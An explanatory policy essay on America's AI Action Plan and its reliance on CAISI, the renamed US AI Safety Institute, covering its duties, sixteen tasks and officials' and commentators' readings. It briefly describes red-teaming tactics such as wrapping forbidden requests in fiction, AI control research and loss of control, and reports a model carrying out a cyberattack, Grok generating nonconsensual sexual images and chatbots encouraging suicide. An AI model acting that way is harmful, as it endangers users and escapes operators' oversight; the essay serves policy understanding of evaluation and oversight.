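# America's AI Action Plan and its reliance on CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute

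## From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, sets out tasks for federal agencies, meant to keep the United States ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI). About sixteen of those tasks involve the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office that tests the most capable AI models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, seven weeks before publishing the plan. It has since renamed the office again, and the office's NIST web page is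 now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

A common claim is that the administration plays down AI safety in the plan yet relies on CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

Whether the administration plays down safety and whether it relies on CAISI are separate questions. The first depends on what "safety" covers. In Biden-era documents, it included deliberate misuse of a model, accidents, discrimination, invasions of privacy and the behavior of systems that act on their own. The extreme case of such behavior is loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. An administration can drop the word and keep some of this work. On the second question, assigning CAISI a long list of tasks does not give it the money, staff and legal power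 to carry them out.

### The institute under Biden

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute the same week in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The department wanted the institute to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments for researchers to test for new risks. It also wanted the institute to work with similar bodies in allied countries, including the UK's.

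The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been one of the main people behind Biden's order. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public conversation at the Washington think tank CSIS, she described an office that tested new models before release, wrote guidance for developers and researched open questions, such as why models produce some of their outputs. It dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Kelly left older kinds of machine learning, such as those a bank might use in lending decisions, to the regulators who already had authority over them.

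The institute could not order a company to do anything. Kelly called it "not a regulatory organization" and linked this to the need to stay nimble in a fast-moving field. Its July 2024 draft guidance on preventing the misuse of models contained seven objectives and 21 practices, all voluntary. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why the government should test models at all when companies already want safe products to sell. Kelly answered that the stakes were too high to leave testing to the companies, and that federal agencies had relevant expertise. The defense and intelligence agencies knew about cyberattacks, and the health, energy and homeland security departments knew about biological risks. Kelly also thought somebody had to set a common standard, because each laboratory was following its own practices.

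### How a voluntary agreement leads to a test

The institute had no legal powers, so it needed a company's consent to see a model before the public did. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave that consent in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent that is usually not legally binding. The institute would receive access to major new models before and after their release, and would work with the companies to research how to measure and reduce risks. It would also collaborate with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

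A test begins when the developer gives the evaluators access to the model. Developers frequently provide a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement of further agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A publicly released model will normally refuse to help with a weapon, and evaluators learn little from the refusal about what the model could do for someone who got around it.

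The evaluators then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves under attack. Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the institute, describes the methods in *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). Some evaluations are scored sets of questions. These become outdated quickly, because once the answers leak into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Another method is red-teaming, in which people or other AI models act as attackers. They first try a wide range of attacks, such as wrapping a forbidden request in a fictional story or spreading it over a long conversation, and then concentrate on the weak points they find. To judge the results, evaluators weigh the likelihood of a harm against its size. They also consider marginal risk,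 which is what the model adds to what a person could already find elsewhere.

The findings go to the developer and to the government. In a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, archived as AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), Biden told the institute to share its results before a model was deployed with the developer, the president's national security adviser and, as appropriate, other agencies. The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year. Its own tests were unclassified. The National Security Agency was to build up classified testing for cyber threats, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological threats.

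Biden's memorandum also set a target of preliminary tests on at least two frontier models within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation". The whole arrangement depended on that cooperation. If the institute found something alarming, it could warn the developer and recommend a fix, but the company decided whether to release the model.

### Early 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. The revocation did not by itself close the institute because, as Knight pointed out, the order had not directly mentioned it. The Commerce Department had set up the institute to support the department's work under the order. On 23 January 2025, three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). In it he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and told agencies to suspend, revise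 or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI dominance. Both the institute and Biden's memorandum, which he had issued to fulfill a subsection of the revoked order, seem to have fallen within that review.

Kelly left in early February, and her departure made the institute's direction under Trump unclear, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The institute did not attend the international AI summit in Paris that month. It also narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, and the administration was proposing to shrink NIST's budget.

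NIST itself was losing senior people. *NIST Announcements* (2025), a set of slides from 10 June by acting director Craig Burkhardt, lists seven leadership changes, and six of the seven officials held their posts in an acting capacity. The changes are a sign of turnover among NIST's leaders, but the slides don't show how many staff the agency lost.

In May, Axios reported, citing two sources, that the office's new name would be "Center for AI Safety and Leadership". One of the sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. If the report was right, officials were still willing to use the word "safety" shortly before they dropped it, and they had drafted largely the same duties for the office before they settled on its name. The change of name alone is therefore weak evidence of a change in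 the work.

### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

Howard Lutnick announced the final name in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which uses the word "safety" only as part of the old name. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

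The institute had no power to make regulations, so Lutnick's complaint about them fits Biden's AI policy in general better than it fits the institute. He went on to say that CAISI would ensure that AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards," so he was not rejecting national security tests as such.

He then gave the center six duties.

| CAISI's duty, June 2025 | The old institute's work |
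| --- | --- |
| Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards | Kept, though the 2023 task covered safety as well as security |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Kept, with a shorter list of risks |
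| Assess the abilities of US and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Mostly new. Biden had asked the institute for ways to measure models' general abilities, but gave a study of US competitiveness to his economic advisers |
| Assess security flaws and foreign influence arising from adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in) | New |
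| Coordinate evaluations with the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments, and ensure US dominance of international AI standards | Changed. The institute had worked with its counterparts abroad to align their approaches |

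Some of the wording also carried over. Biden's memorandum made the institute the "primary United States Government point of contact" with AI developers for voluntary testing, and Lutnick made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for much the same purpose. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* also reported that guidance and testing would continue, and described the advocacy against foreign regulation as new.

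The six duties leave out several parts of the old mission. One is authenticating AI-generated content. Nextgov recalled that in March 2024 Kelly had put watermarking, which marks content so that people can tell real from synthetic, near the center of the institute's vision. Biden had also wanted the institute's tests to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate, and had asked it for guidance on the use of models to harass or impersonate people. Lutnick mentioned none of this, nor did he specify that evaluations should take place before a model's release, although the center continued to test unreleased models.

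Loss of control is missing too. The closest subject under Biden was "system autonomy". His memorandum told the institute to test whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Knight likewise recalled that the early mandate centered on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop more AI. Autonomy is not the same as loss of control, but operators can only lose control of a system that can act for itself, so these tests came closer to the problem than anything else the institute had been told to do.

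The memorandum lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy as risks for testing. Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks" are the first three, in the same order, without the fourth. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, though he gave no reason for it. The words "such as" before his examples leave the list open, and nothing in the statement forbids work on autonomy. But the word "demonstrable" weighs against including it, because in mid-2025 an evaluator could show a model helping with a cyberattack far more easily than a model escaping its operators' control. Lutnick mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems and next to backdoors, where the concern is what a foreign developer may have planted.

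### Who wrote the plan, and what force it has

Trump had commissioned the plan in Executive Order 14179, which gave three White House officials 180 days to submit a plan for sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. All three signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025): Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that Rubio was also serving as secretary of state. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as the main staff drafter.

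The plan is a set of what its signatories call "policy recommendations", listed under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". It is not a law, regulation or executive order. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), described the recommendations to its clients as "nonbinding policy goals". A typical item names a lead agency and an activity. One recommends that the Commerce Department, through CAISI, study Chinese frontier models for alignment with Communist Party talking points and publish evaluations "as appropriate", but sets no deadline or budget. Even the order behind the plan gives nobody a right to sue, and agencies must carry it out within existing law and the money Congress has appropriated.

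The plan still influences federal agencies because they answer to the president, whose advisers wrote of "clear policy goals for near-term execution". An agency head who ignored an item would break no law but might well have to explain why to the White House. The plan could therefore bring CAISI work and standing, but it could not appropriate money for the center or give it the power to demand a model from an unwilling company.

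## What the plan says about safety and what it asks of CAISI

The word "safety" occurs once in the plan, including its introduction, as part of "safety-critical" in a passage on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The term refers to settings where a failure could hurt people. The White House wants AI systems in such settings to be robust and "secure-by-design", and to raise an alert when their performance shifts or when someone attacks them, for example by tampering with their training data. "Safe" also occurs once, in a footnote that gives the title of Biden's revoked executive order. Seven headings contain "security" or "secure", counting "cybersecurity" and "biosecurity", but none contains "safety" or "safe".

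The word "safety" has almost disappeared, remaining only in one sentence that calls for safer systems. An official could make the same call without the word, so counting its uses is a poor measure of the plan's content. The dangers the plan covers and what the White House proposed to do about them are a better guide.

### The race and the risks left out

The plan's full title is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and its first sentence places the United States in a race for "global dominance" in AI. In the introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio compare this to the space race. They want the country to develop and distribute AI faster than its competitors and to dismantle regulations that hold companies back, and they call the Biden administration's actions "dangerous". They address risks from AI itself in the last of the plan's three principles, after benefits for workers and freedom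 from ideological bias. There they write that the country must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing its technology and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". This is broader than the "demonstrable risks" in Lutnick's June statement, because unforeseen risks can't yet be demonstrated.

The recommended actions begin with deregulation. The White House budget office is to work with all agencies to revise or repeal rules and guidance that unnecessarily hinder AI. Agencies that fund AI projects are to consider a state's AI regulations before funding anything there. The White House accepts that states may pass "prudent laws" but gives no example.

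A later passage encourages open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House lists their advantages for startups, academic researchers and businesses that can't send sensitive data to an outside company. It leaves out the main safety objection, that users can also remove a model's safeguards and the developer can't recall the model after release. This omission is better evidence than the word count that the administration plays down safety.

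In the plan, the White House also asks NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) contains few such references. Its running text doesn't use the terms "misinformation" or "climate change", although several passages deal with AI's effects on the environment. Diversity, equity and inclusion come up in one of the framework's goals, about an organization's workforce, and in a list of experts who might help design a system.

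NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) has a section on safety, which the White House did not ask NIST to change. In it, NIST recommends rigorous simulation, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down a system that departs from its expected behavior. Elsewhere NIST advises organizations to stop developing or deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. The revision therefore narrows "safety" only in the broad Biden-era sense, which included discrimination. The extent of the cuts is not yet known, because the web version carries a notice that a revised text is in progress.

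The plan also doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work, or use the word "superintelligence". Loss of control is missing too. The White House lists the national security risks of frontier models as cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons, and "novel security vulnerabilities". In the first two cases a person uses the model to do harm, and the third seems to mean that an attacker exploits a flaw. None involves a system acting against its own operators. The plan also leaves out "system autonomy", which Biden had put on the institute's list of risks to test and which was already missing in June.

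### Safety work under other names

The plan still includes a good deal that a safety researcher would recognize, most clearly a research program on interpretability, control and robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, is to lead the program with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Interpretability research tries to work out how a model arrives at its outputs. The White House doesn't define "AI control systems", but researchers generally use "AI control" for methods that would keep a model from doing serious harm even if it tried to. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly when given inputs designed to mislead it.

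Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had also promoted this kind of work, giving interpretability as an example of research on "AI safety and trustworthiness" (text from The American Presidency Project). The Trump administration's plan continues to promote this research but doesn't use that label for it.

The reason for doing the research has also changed. The White House says developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It concludes that the military and others will struggle to use advanced AI "where lives are at stake". The aim is to get more use out of AI, but the same research could also help with worries about loss of control, which start from unpredictable behavior. The risk is that a program manager focused on defense uses will favor ordinary reliability over the study of models that might deceive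 their operators.

The section on biosecurity is the most forceful. Some companies make DNA and similar molecules to order, which a customer could use to build a pathogen. The White House wants every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it wants this rule enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. It also wants suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, presumably so that a buyer rejected by one can't go to another.

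The plan covers accidents in a short section on incident response. It says that AI systems may fail and that the government should prepare to limit the damage to critical services. The White House recommends adding AI to the standards, technical kits and written procedures of the teams that already respond to cyberattacks.

### The sixteen tasks

CAISI has a part in all of these efforts except the screening of DNA orders. The plan names it 17 times, each in a separate recommended action, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also counted 17. One action appears word for word under both frontier models and biosecurity, so there are 16 distinct tasks. The plan has 103 bulleted actions, or 102 without the repeat, so CAISI has a role in roughly one in six.

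| Group | Task | CAISI's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American frontier models | Evaluate frontier models for national security risks | Leads |
| American frontier models | Build and update national security evaluations (printed twice) | Shares |
| American frontier models | Recruit leading AI researchers | Shares |
| American frontier models | Research interpretability, control and robustness | Supports DARPA |
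| American frontier models | Organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems | Shares |
| Foreign models | Evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship | Leads |
| Foreign models | Evaluate the risks of adversaries' AI systems in the US economy | Leads |
| Foreign models | Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Shares |
| Standards and guidance | Publish guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | Shares with the rest of NIST |
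| Standards and guidance | Hold meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year | Leads |
| Standards and guidance | Write standards for high-security AI data centers | Shares |
| Standards and guidance | Publish an intelligence community standard on AI assurance | Is consulted |
| Security and incident response | Help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders | Shares |
| Security and incident response | Set up a center for sharing information on AI threats | Supports Homeland Security |
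| Security and incident response | Bring AI into the standards and tools of incident response teams | Shares with the rest of NIST |
| Security and incident response | Revise the government's cyber incident playbooks | Is consulted |

CAISI leads four of its 16 tasks and shares eight with other agencies or the rest of NIST. In two it supports another agency's project, and in the last two it gives advice. Some of these roles are small. In the playbook task, for instance, CAISI is one of several bodies that an agency's head of information security would have to consult after an incident. The count of 16 therefore overstates CAISI's part in the plan, and the four tasks it leads deserve more weight.

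CAISI's main task for American models is to evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies that know about CBRNE weapons and cyberattacks. The plan covers more kinds of weapon than the three examples in the June statement, and it puts CAISI in charge of the whole effort, whereas Biden had reserved nuclear risks for the Energy Department. The White House gives an unusual reason for testing American models, arguing that because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in its models today are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

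If testing is meant to show what adversaries will be able to do, it has served its purpose once the government understands the results. Biden had also wanted developers to receive the results before they released a model. The plan does not tell CAISI to test models before release or to give developers the results by then, though CAISI could still do both under its agreements with companies. The text alone can be read as asking the center to measure dangers and leaving others to reduce them.

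The most important task on standards and guidance is to help other agencies run their own evaluations. A department that wanted to use a model to sort benefit claims, for example, would follow guidelines from NIST and CAISI to check whether the model suited the job and complied with existing law. The White House also suggests that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. If regulators did so, methods that CAISI had published as voluntary guidance could affect legal decisions. This is one of the few places in the plan where the center's work might bind a company.

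The largest security task, which CAISI shares with the defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies, is to help leading American developers protect their AI from hackers and disloyal employees. The White House presents this as a way to keep America's lead, but it also affects safety, because a thief who copied a model could run it without any of the developer's controls. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the related information-sharing center, which would pass warnings about AI threats between operators of critical infrastructure.

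### How much of this was new

CAISI's main task on foreign models is to assess the risks of Americans using AI systems built by adversaries. Almost all of the task's wording comes from the duties that the U.S. Department of Commerce published seven weeks before the plan.

One task in the White House's July plan combines two duties CAISI already had in June, in reverse order and with nearly the same wording. One June duty was to look for security flaws, "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems", and "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". The July task begins with these, omitting the word "covert". It ends with the list from the other duty, which covered the capabilities of American and adversary systems, "the adoption of foreign AI systems, and the state of international AI competition".

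The White House added little. It specified that it was concerned with foreign systems "in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy", and that CAISI should collaborate with national security agencies, though coordination with such agencies was already among CAISI's June duties.

Evaluating American frontier models is also a duty CAISI has had since June, though the plan words it differently, and so is building evaluations with national security agencies. The case that the administration relies on CAISI for safety rests mainly on these three tasks, all of which the center already had. The plan's additions are mostly peripheral. CAISI gains a supporting role in DARPA's research and a part in data center standards and incident response. Of the four tasks it leads, only the twice-yearly meetings and the study of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points are new, and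 neither deals with the most serious dangers.

One duty Lutnick set for CAISI in June, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, has no counterpart among the plan's 16 tasks. Under the plan, the State and Commerce departments are to argue for American approaches in international bodies, with no mention of CAISI there.

The repetition still has some value for the center. One cabinet secretary backed the duties in June, and three White House officials put their names to them in July in a government-wide plan. But treating the plan's tasks and the June duties as separate signs of reliance on CAISI counts much of the same work twice.

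### No budget, deadline or duty to cooperate

The White House attached no money to any of the 16 tasks. It wants federal agencies, including CAISI, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, but mentions no posts or salaries to attract them. The only schedule it sets is for meetings, which must be held at least twice a year. According to *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the administration was to take the plan's actions "in the coming weeks and months".

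Biden's memorandum was more exact, giving the institute 180 days to issue guidance on managing the risks of powerful models and 270 days to send the president a first report on its findings. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* notes that the Trump administration also set timelines, in executive orders that accompanied the plan. But Jenny Marron of IAPS observed that the three orders dealt only with the parts of the plan that promote American AI development, and she wondered whether there would be orders for the security parts too.

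The plan also does not require any developer to submit a model for testing. The White House writes that whether and how to release a model, open or closed, is "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan recommends enforcement rather than voluntary promises for DNA orders, but it recommends partnership for frontier models. A company that withheld its model from CAISI would therefore not violate the plan.

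## How officials and commentators read the plan

Michael Kratsios, one of the plan's three signatories, described his hopes for NIST the day after publication, at an event held by the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group. FedScoop's *Kratsios*, a news report on the event, quotes him as saying that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and made it an agency for testing the safety of models. He singled out the old institute's "x-risk evals", meaning tests for existential risks to humanity. "I think we kind of lost our way there," he said. He said NIST should go "back to basics", meaning standards and the science of measurement.

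This sounds like a rejection of CAISI's main task under the plan, which is to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. Yet Kratsios had put his name to the plan the day before.

### Kratsios on testing and measurement

Kratsios wanted NIST to work out a good method for evaluating models, which companies could then use to run as many tests as they liked. MeriTalk's *Kratsios Tells NIST to Go Back to Basics on AI Standards* reports that he thought the finance industry, for example, should set its own measures of a good model without the government's help.

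Kratsios said more a week after the plan came out, in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). Gregory Allen, who had questioned Elizabeth Kelly about the old institute, interviewed him. When Allen asked about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Kratsios defended government testing. He explained that a biologist has to sit in front of the model and try to get dangerous answers out of it. This is slow work that few people can do, and the government already employs such people at its national laboratories.

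When Allen brought up CAISI, Kratsios talked about measurement. He said that having a biologist question a model gives some answer, but he doubted that the method would scale or that countries could standardize it. He wanted CAISI to work on that problem, while the weapons experts and the software for running their tests would be at places like the Energy Department.

The plan has CAISI lead the evaluations, with the agencies that have weapons expertise as partners, while in Kratsios's version the center might design tests that others run. He may have been simplifying for a general audience, and he didn't withdraw the task. But if Kratsios, who signed the plan, saw CAISI mainly as a measurement laboratory, the plan's long list of evaluation tasks for the center is weaker evidence of reliance than it seems.

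Kratsios also used "existential risk" loosely. At CSIS he applied the term to the weapons risks Allen had raised. He called work on them "critically important" but said it was one item in a document that covered 90 others, and "not front and center". So the "x-risk evals" he had complained about probably overlap with the national security evaluations he had just endorsed. He seems to have objected at least partly to how prominent such tests were in Biden's policy.

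He was less fair to the old institute when he told Allen that the Biden administration had created it to evaluate risks related to diversity, equity and inclusion, among others. Biden did want its tests to address discrimination, but the early mandate, as Christina Knight recalled it, centered on much graver dangers.

Kratsios went further at a House hearing in January 2026, where he complained of an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). He argued that most companies will use models adapted to a particular job with data that the frontier developers never had. A bank or hospital therefore needs a way to measure its own model. This is a good reason to spend more on measurement, but not to spend less on frontier testing, because the danger of an AI-assisted weapon depends on what the most capable models can do, however few they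 are.

By July 2026 his emphasis had changed. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that he wanted the center to recruit talented people for "the important work of testing and evaluation of these models". He spoke the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack. FedScoop doesn't quote him on whether the attack influenced him.

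### Ball on what the plan left unsaid

Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, gave several interviews after he left the White House in August 2025. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said he sent each agency the passages that concerned it for approval, and the Commerce Department saw almost everything because its name came up so often. Commerce, which houses CAISI, therefore had a chance to object to the center's tasks before the White House published them. Ball said the plan surprised no agency's leaders.

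Ball spoke most openly about safety in June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He said he had written both for people in Washington in 2025 and for the same people in the near future, when they would be more "AGI pilled", or readier to believe in very powerful AI. He hoped they would then reread the plan and understand it differently.

He also wished he had been more explicit about AI agents that can do many kinds of work, and he thought the plan could have included guidance for officials on how not to panic once AI became frightening. He said the plan was "relatively silent" on AI governance partly because of a "tough Overton window" in the administration, meaning that few ideas on the subject were acceptable there. He also thought much of AI governance should be left to Congress, and the plan covered only what the executive branch could do by itself. He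 believed senior officials were now reinventing some of the plan's ideas, including using CAISI and building technical competence in government.

Ball helped draft the plan, and he gave this flattering account a year later, when he was about to join OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center tests. But his earlier remarks are consistent with it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, recorded soon after he left government, he said that many on the right would once have dismissed loss of control as "lefty doomer stuff", but were now coming to the issue through concerns about political bias. Someone who worries that a model is biased soon has to ask how anyone can know what values it holds, or whether it will do what its makers want. Ball also told Statecraft that he had expected newspapers to call the plan reckless about safety.

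His account helps explain why the plan includes research on interpretability and control but does not mention loss of control. However, it is evidence only of what he intended as the drafter, and Kratsios, his superior, described the plan without suggesting that it had a second audience.

### Better than its rhetoric

At first, commentators outside the government had little to judge except the plan's text. Their opinions are evidence of how people received the plan, but not of what CAISI later did with it.

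The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, went through the recommendations one by one and found them "far superior to the rhetoric". His approval carries some weight because he worries a great deal about advanced AI. He was pleasantly surprised that the plan included interpretability and control at all, and he welcomed its evaluations of frontier models even though the stated reasons for them left out the dangers he considered most important. He thought the plan's drafters were trying to prepare for AGI as best they could without saying so. Ball said much the same about himself a year later.

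"Secure is the new code word," Mowshowitz wrote of the plan's section on secure-by-design AI, but he did not treat "secure" as equivalent to "safe". In the same sentence he complained of an "impoverished threat model", because the section deals with faulty or malicious inputs to an AI system. A system could withstand all such inputs and still pursue an aim its operators did not intend.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) also praised the plan's standard-setting by CAISI and other agencies, its proposals on evaluation, and its attention to interpretability and control. It expected each of the plan's three actions on interpretability to be useful for frontier AI security.

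The plan's wording supports this favorable reading on research and testing, but less so on open-weight models, where the White House left out the main safety objection. Mowshowitz noticed the gap too, pointing out that nobody can guarantee a model's values once others are free to modify it. He also reports that Harlan Stewart thought the plan had some good things in it but did not take seriously what David Sacks, another of its signatories, had called a "potential successor species". Mowshowitz accepted the criticism and added that most of the precautions lacked urgency and force.

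### A narrower mission

Others, including Kratsios, took the change of name and rhetoric at face value. He told the House in January 2026 that turning a safety institute into one for standards and innovation was one of the administration's "important and big steps".

Some people welcomed the plan. Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Juan Londono, who found it "refreshing" that the administration had moved away from the pessimism of recent AI policy and liked the focus on getting AI right "instead of how not to get it wrong". Londono's argument is against making safety the organizing aim of policy, and one can accept it without opposing tests for dangerous abilities. The plan largely fits his description, since most of it concerns growth and infrastructure and the tests come near the end.

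Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on research and technology, saw more continuity, saying at the January hearing that the AI Safety Institute and CAISI performed "many of the same functions". He thought it unhealthy for each administration to create a new body for long-term work, and wanted Congress to establish the center in law.

Obernolte is right about national security testing, which the center kept. The loss is in testing for harms to people that don't threaten the country. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, gave examples in her opening statement, Lofgren (2026), *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had just produced thousands of sexual images of people who had not consented, some of them children, and other chatbots had encouraged troubled users to kill themselves. CAISI could complete all 16 of its tasks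 without testing a model for either problem.

The best defense of the narrower mission is that other bodies can deal with such harms. Kratsios told CSIS that regulation should follow the use of AI, so that the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, would regulate AI in medical diagnosis. Kelly had taken a similar view of AI in bank lending. This approach works best where a regulator already exists, but a general-purpose chatbot that talks to a suicidal teenager doesn't clearly fall under any of the agencies Kratsios named.

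### Tests without rules

Congressional Democrats made a more basic complaint the day after the plan came out. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, they said they were "alarmed by the absence of regulatory structure" in it. They warned that developers of increasingly powerful models, including AGI, would work in a "wild west" with no accountability, while the White House threatened the funding of states that tried to regulate AI themselves. On this view, CAISI cannot replace binding rules because it can only ask companies for access to their models.

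Lofgren's position in January was milder. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* that she expressed general support for the plan but thought it did too little about the risks. She also objected to a December 2025 presidential order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws.

The plan's text supports the Democrats' main point, since it creates no duty for developers of frontier models. Their claim about the states was partly a guess. The White House wrote that it should not interfere with states' "prudent laws", and Mowshowitz, who shared the Democrats' worry, thought the main reason for it lay outside the plan. The December order made their guess look more plausible than it had in July.

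Ball's point about Congress is a partial reply. A plan for the executive branch could not make new law, but the White House could have asked Congress for one, as it later did for a national framework to replace state rules. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organization, Ball called himself a "regulation sceptic" who nevertheless worried about how the AI revolution would turn out. His deeper reason for caution about regulation was a fear that early rules would lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the future people wanted to avoid.

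Kratsios gave CSIS the example of Biden's executive order, which had required developers to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. He said developers had since trained more than 33 models above that limit, which a think tank had "pulled out of thin air". The example shows how quickly a fixed number can go out of date, but not that every rule would, because a government could revise the number or base the requirement on what a model can do.

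### More work than means

Complaints about CAISI's resources come mostly from people who want it to succeed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considers the center responsible for much of the work the plan requires to prepare the country for advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* that the government's present capacity is "insufficient" for extreme threats from frontier AI. It proposes a much larger "CAISI+" that would have its own high-security computers and could give emergency assessments directly to the president.

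In 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the center as "only peripherally involved" in the administration's decisions about particular models.

Ball's interviews contain the best answer, but it is only a partial one. He told Statecraft that he chose actions that agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets. The plan therefore left out new money by design, and nothing in it requires powers that CAISI lacks. But CAISI may have the power to start a task without having enough people to do it well. Ball also said that the provisions of executive orders that agencies actually carry out are the ones with deadlines, and the plan gives CAISI almost no deadlines.

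Even Kratsios saw room to improve CAISI's legal standing. He told CSIS in July 2025 that Congress could give the center "statutory cover" for its long-term work. When Obernolte asked him in January whether Congress should do so, he called CAISI very important and talked about standards but did not answer yes or no.

### Where the readings conflict

Most of these opinions are compatible, but two disagreements remain. Someone could believe that CAISI's tasks are well chosen, narrower than the old institute's and too many for its staff, and still want binding rules.

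One question is whether loss of control falls within CAISI's mission. At the January hearing, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked Kratsios about superintelligence and AI that improves itself. Kratsios said the government should fund researchers to study such issues, but warned against regulating "hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way". He did not mention CAISI, though his language recalls the "demonstrable risks" that Lutnick had told the center to focus on. Obernolte, by contrast, told Kratsios in July 2026 that the "loss of control at OpenAI" showed how urgent the center's mission was.

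The official wording is consistent with both men's readings. The plan's list of national security risks doesn't include loss of control, but its introduction calls for monitoring "unforeseen risks", and CAISI is to support the research on control. The center's current mission statement, on its NIST page, covers evaluations of "SI capabilities that may pose risks to national security", where SI stands for superintelligence. A model's ability to escape its operators could easily count as such a capability. CAISI is therefore free to test for loss of control but has no clear instruction to do so. Whether it does depends largely on which risks its superiors accept as demonstrated, and a single incident can change their view without any revision of the plan.

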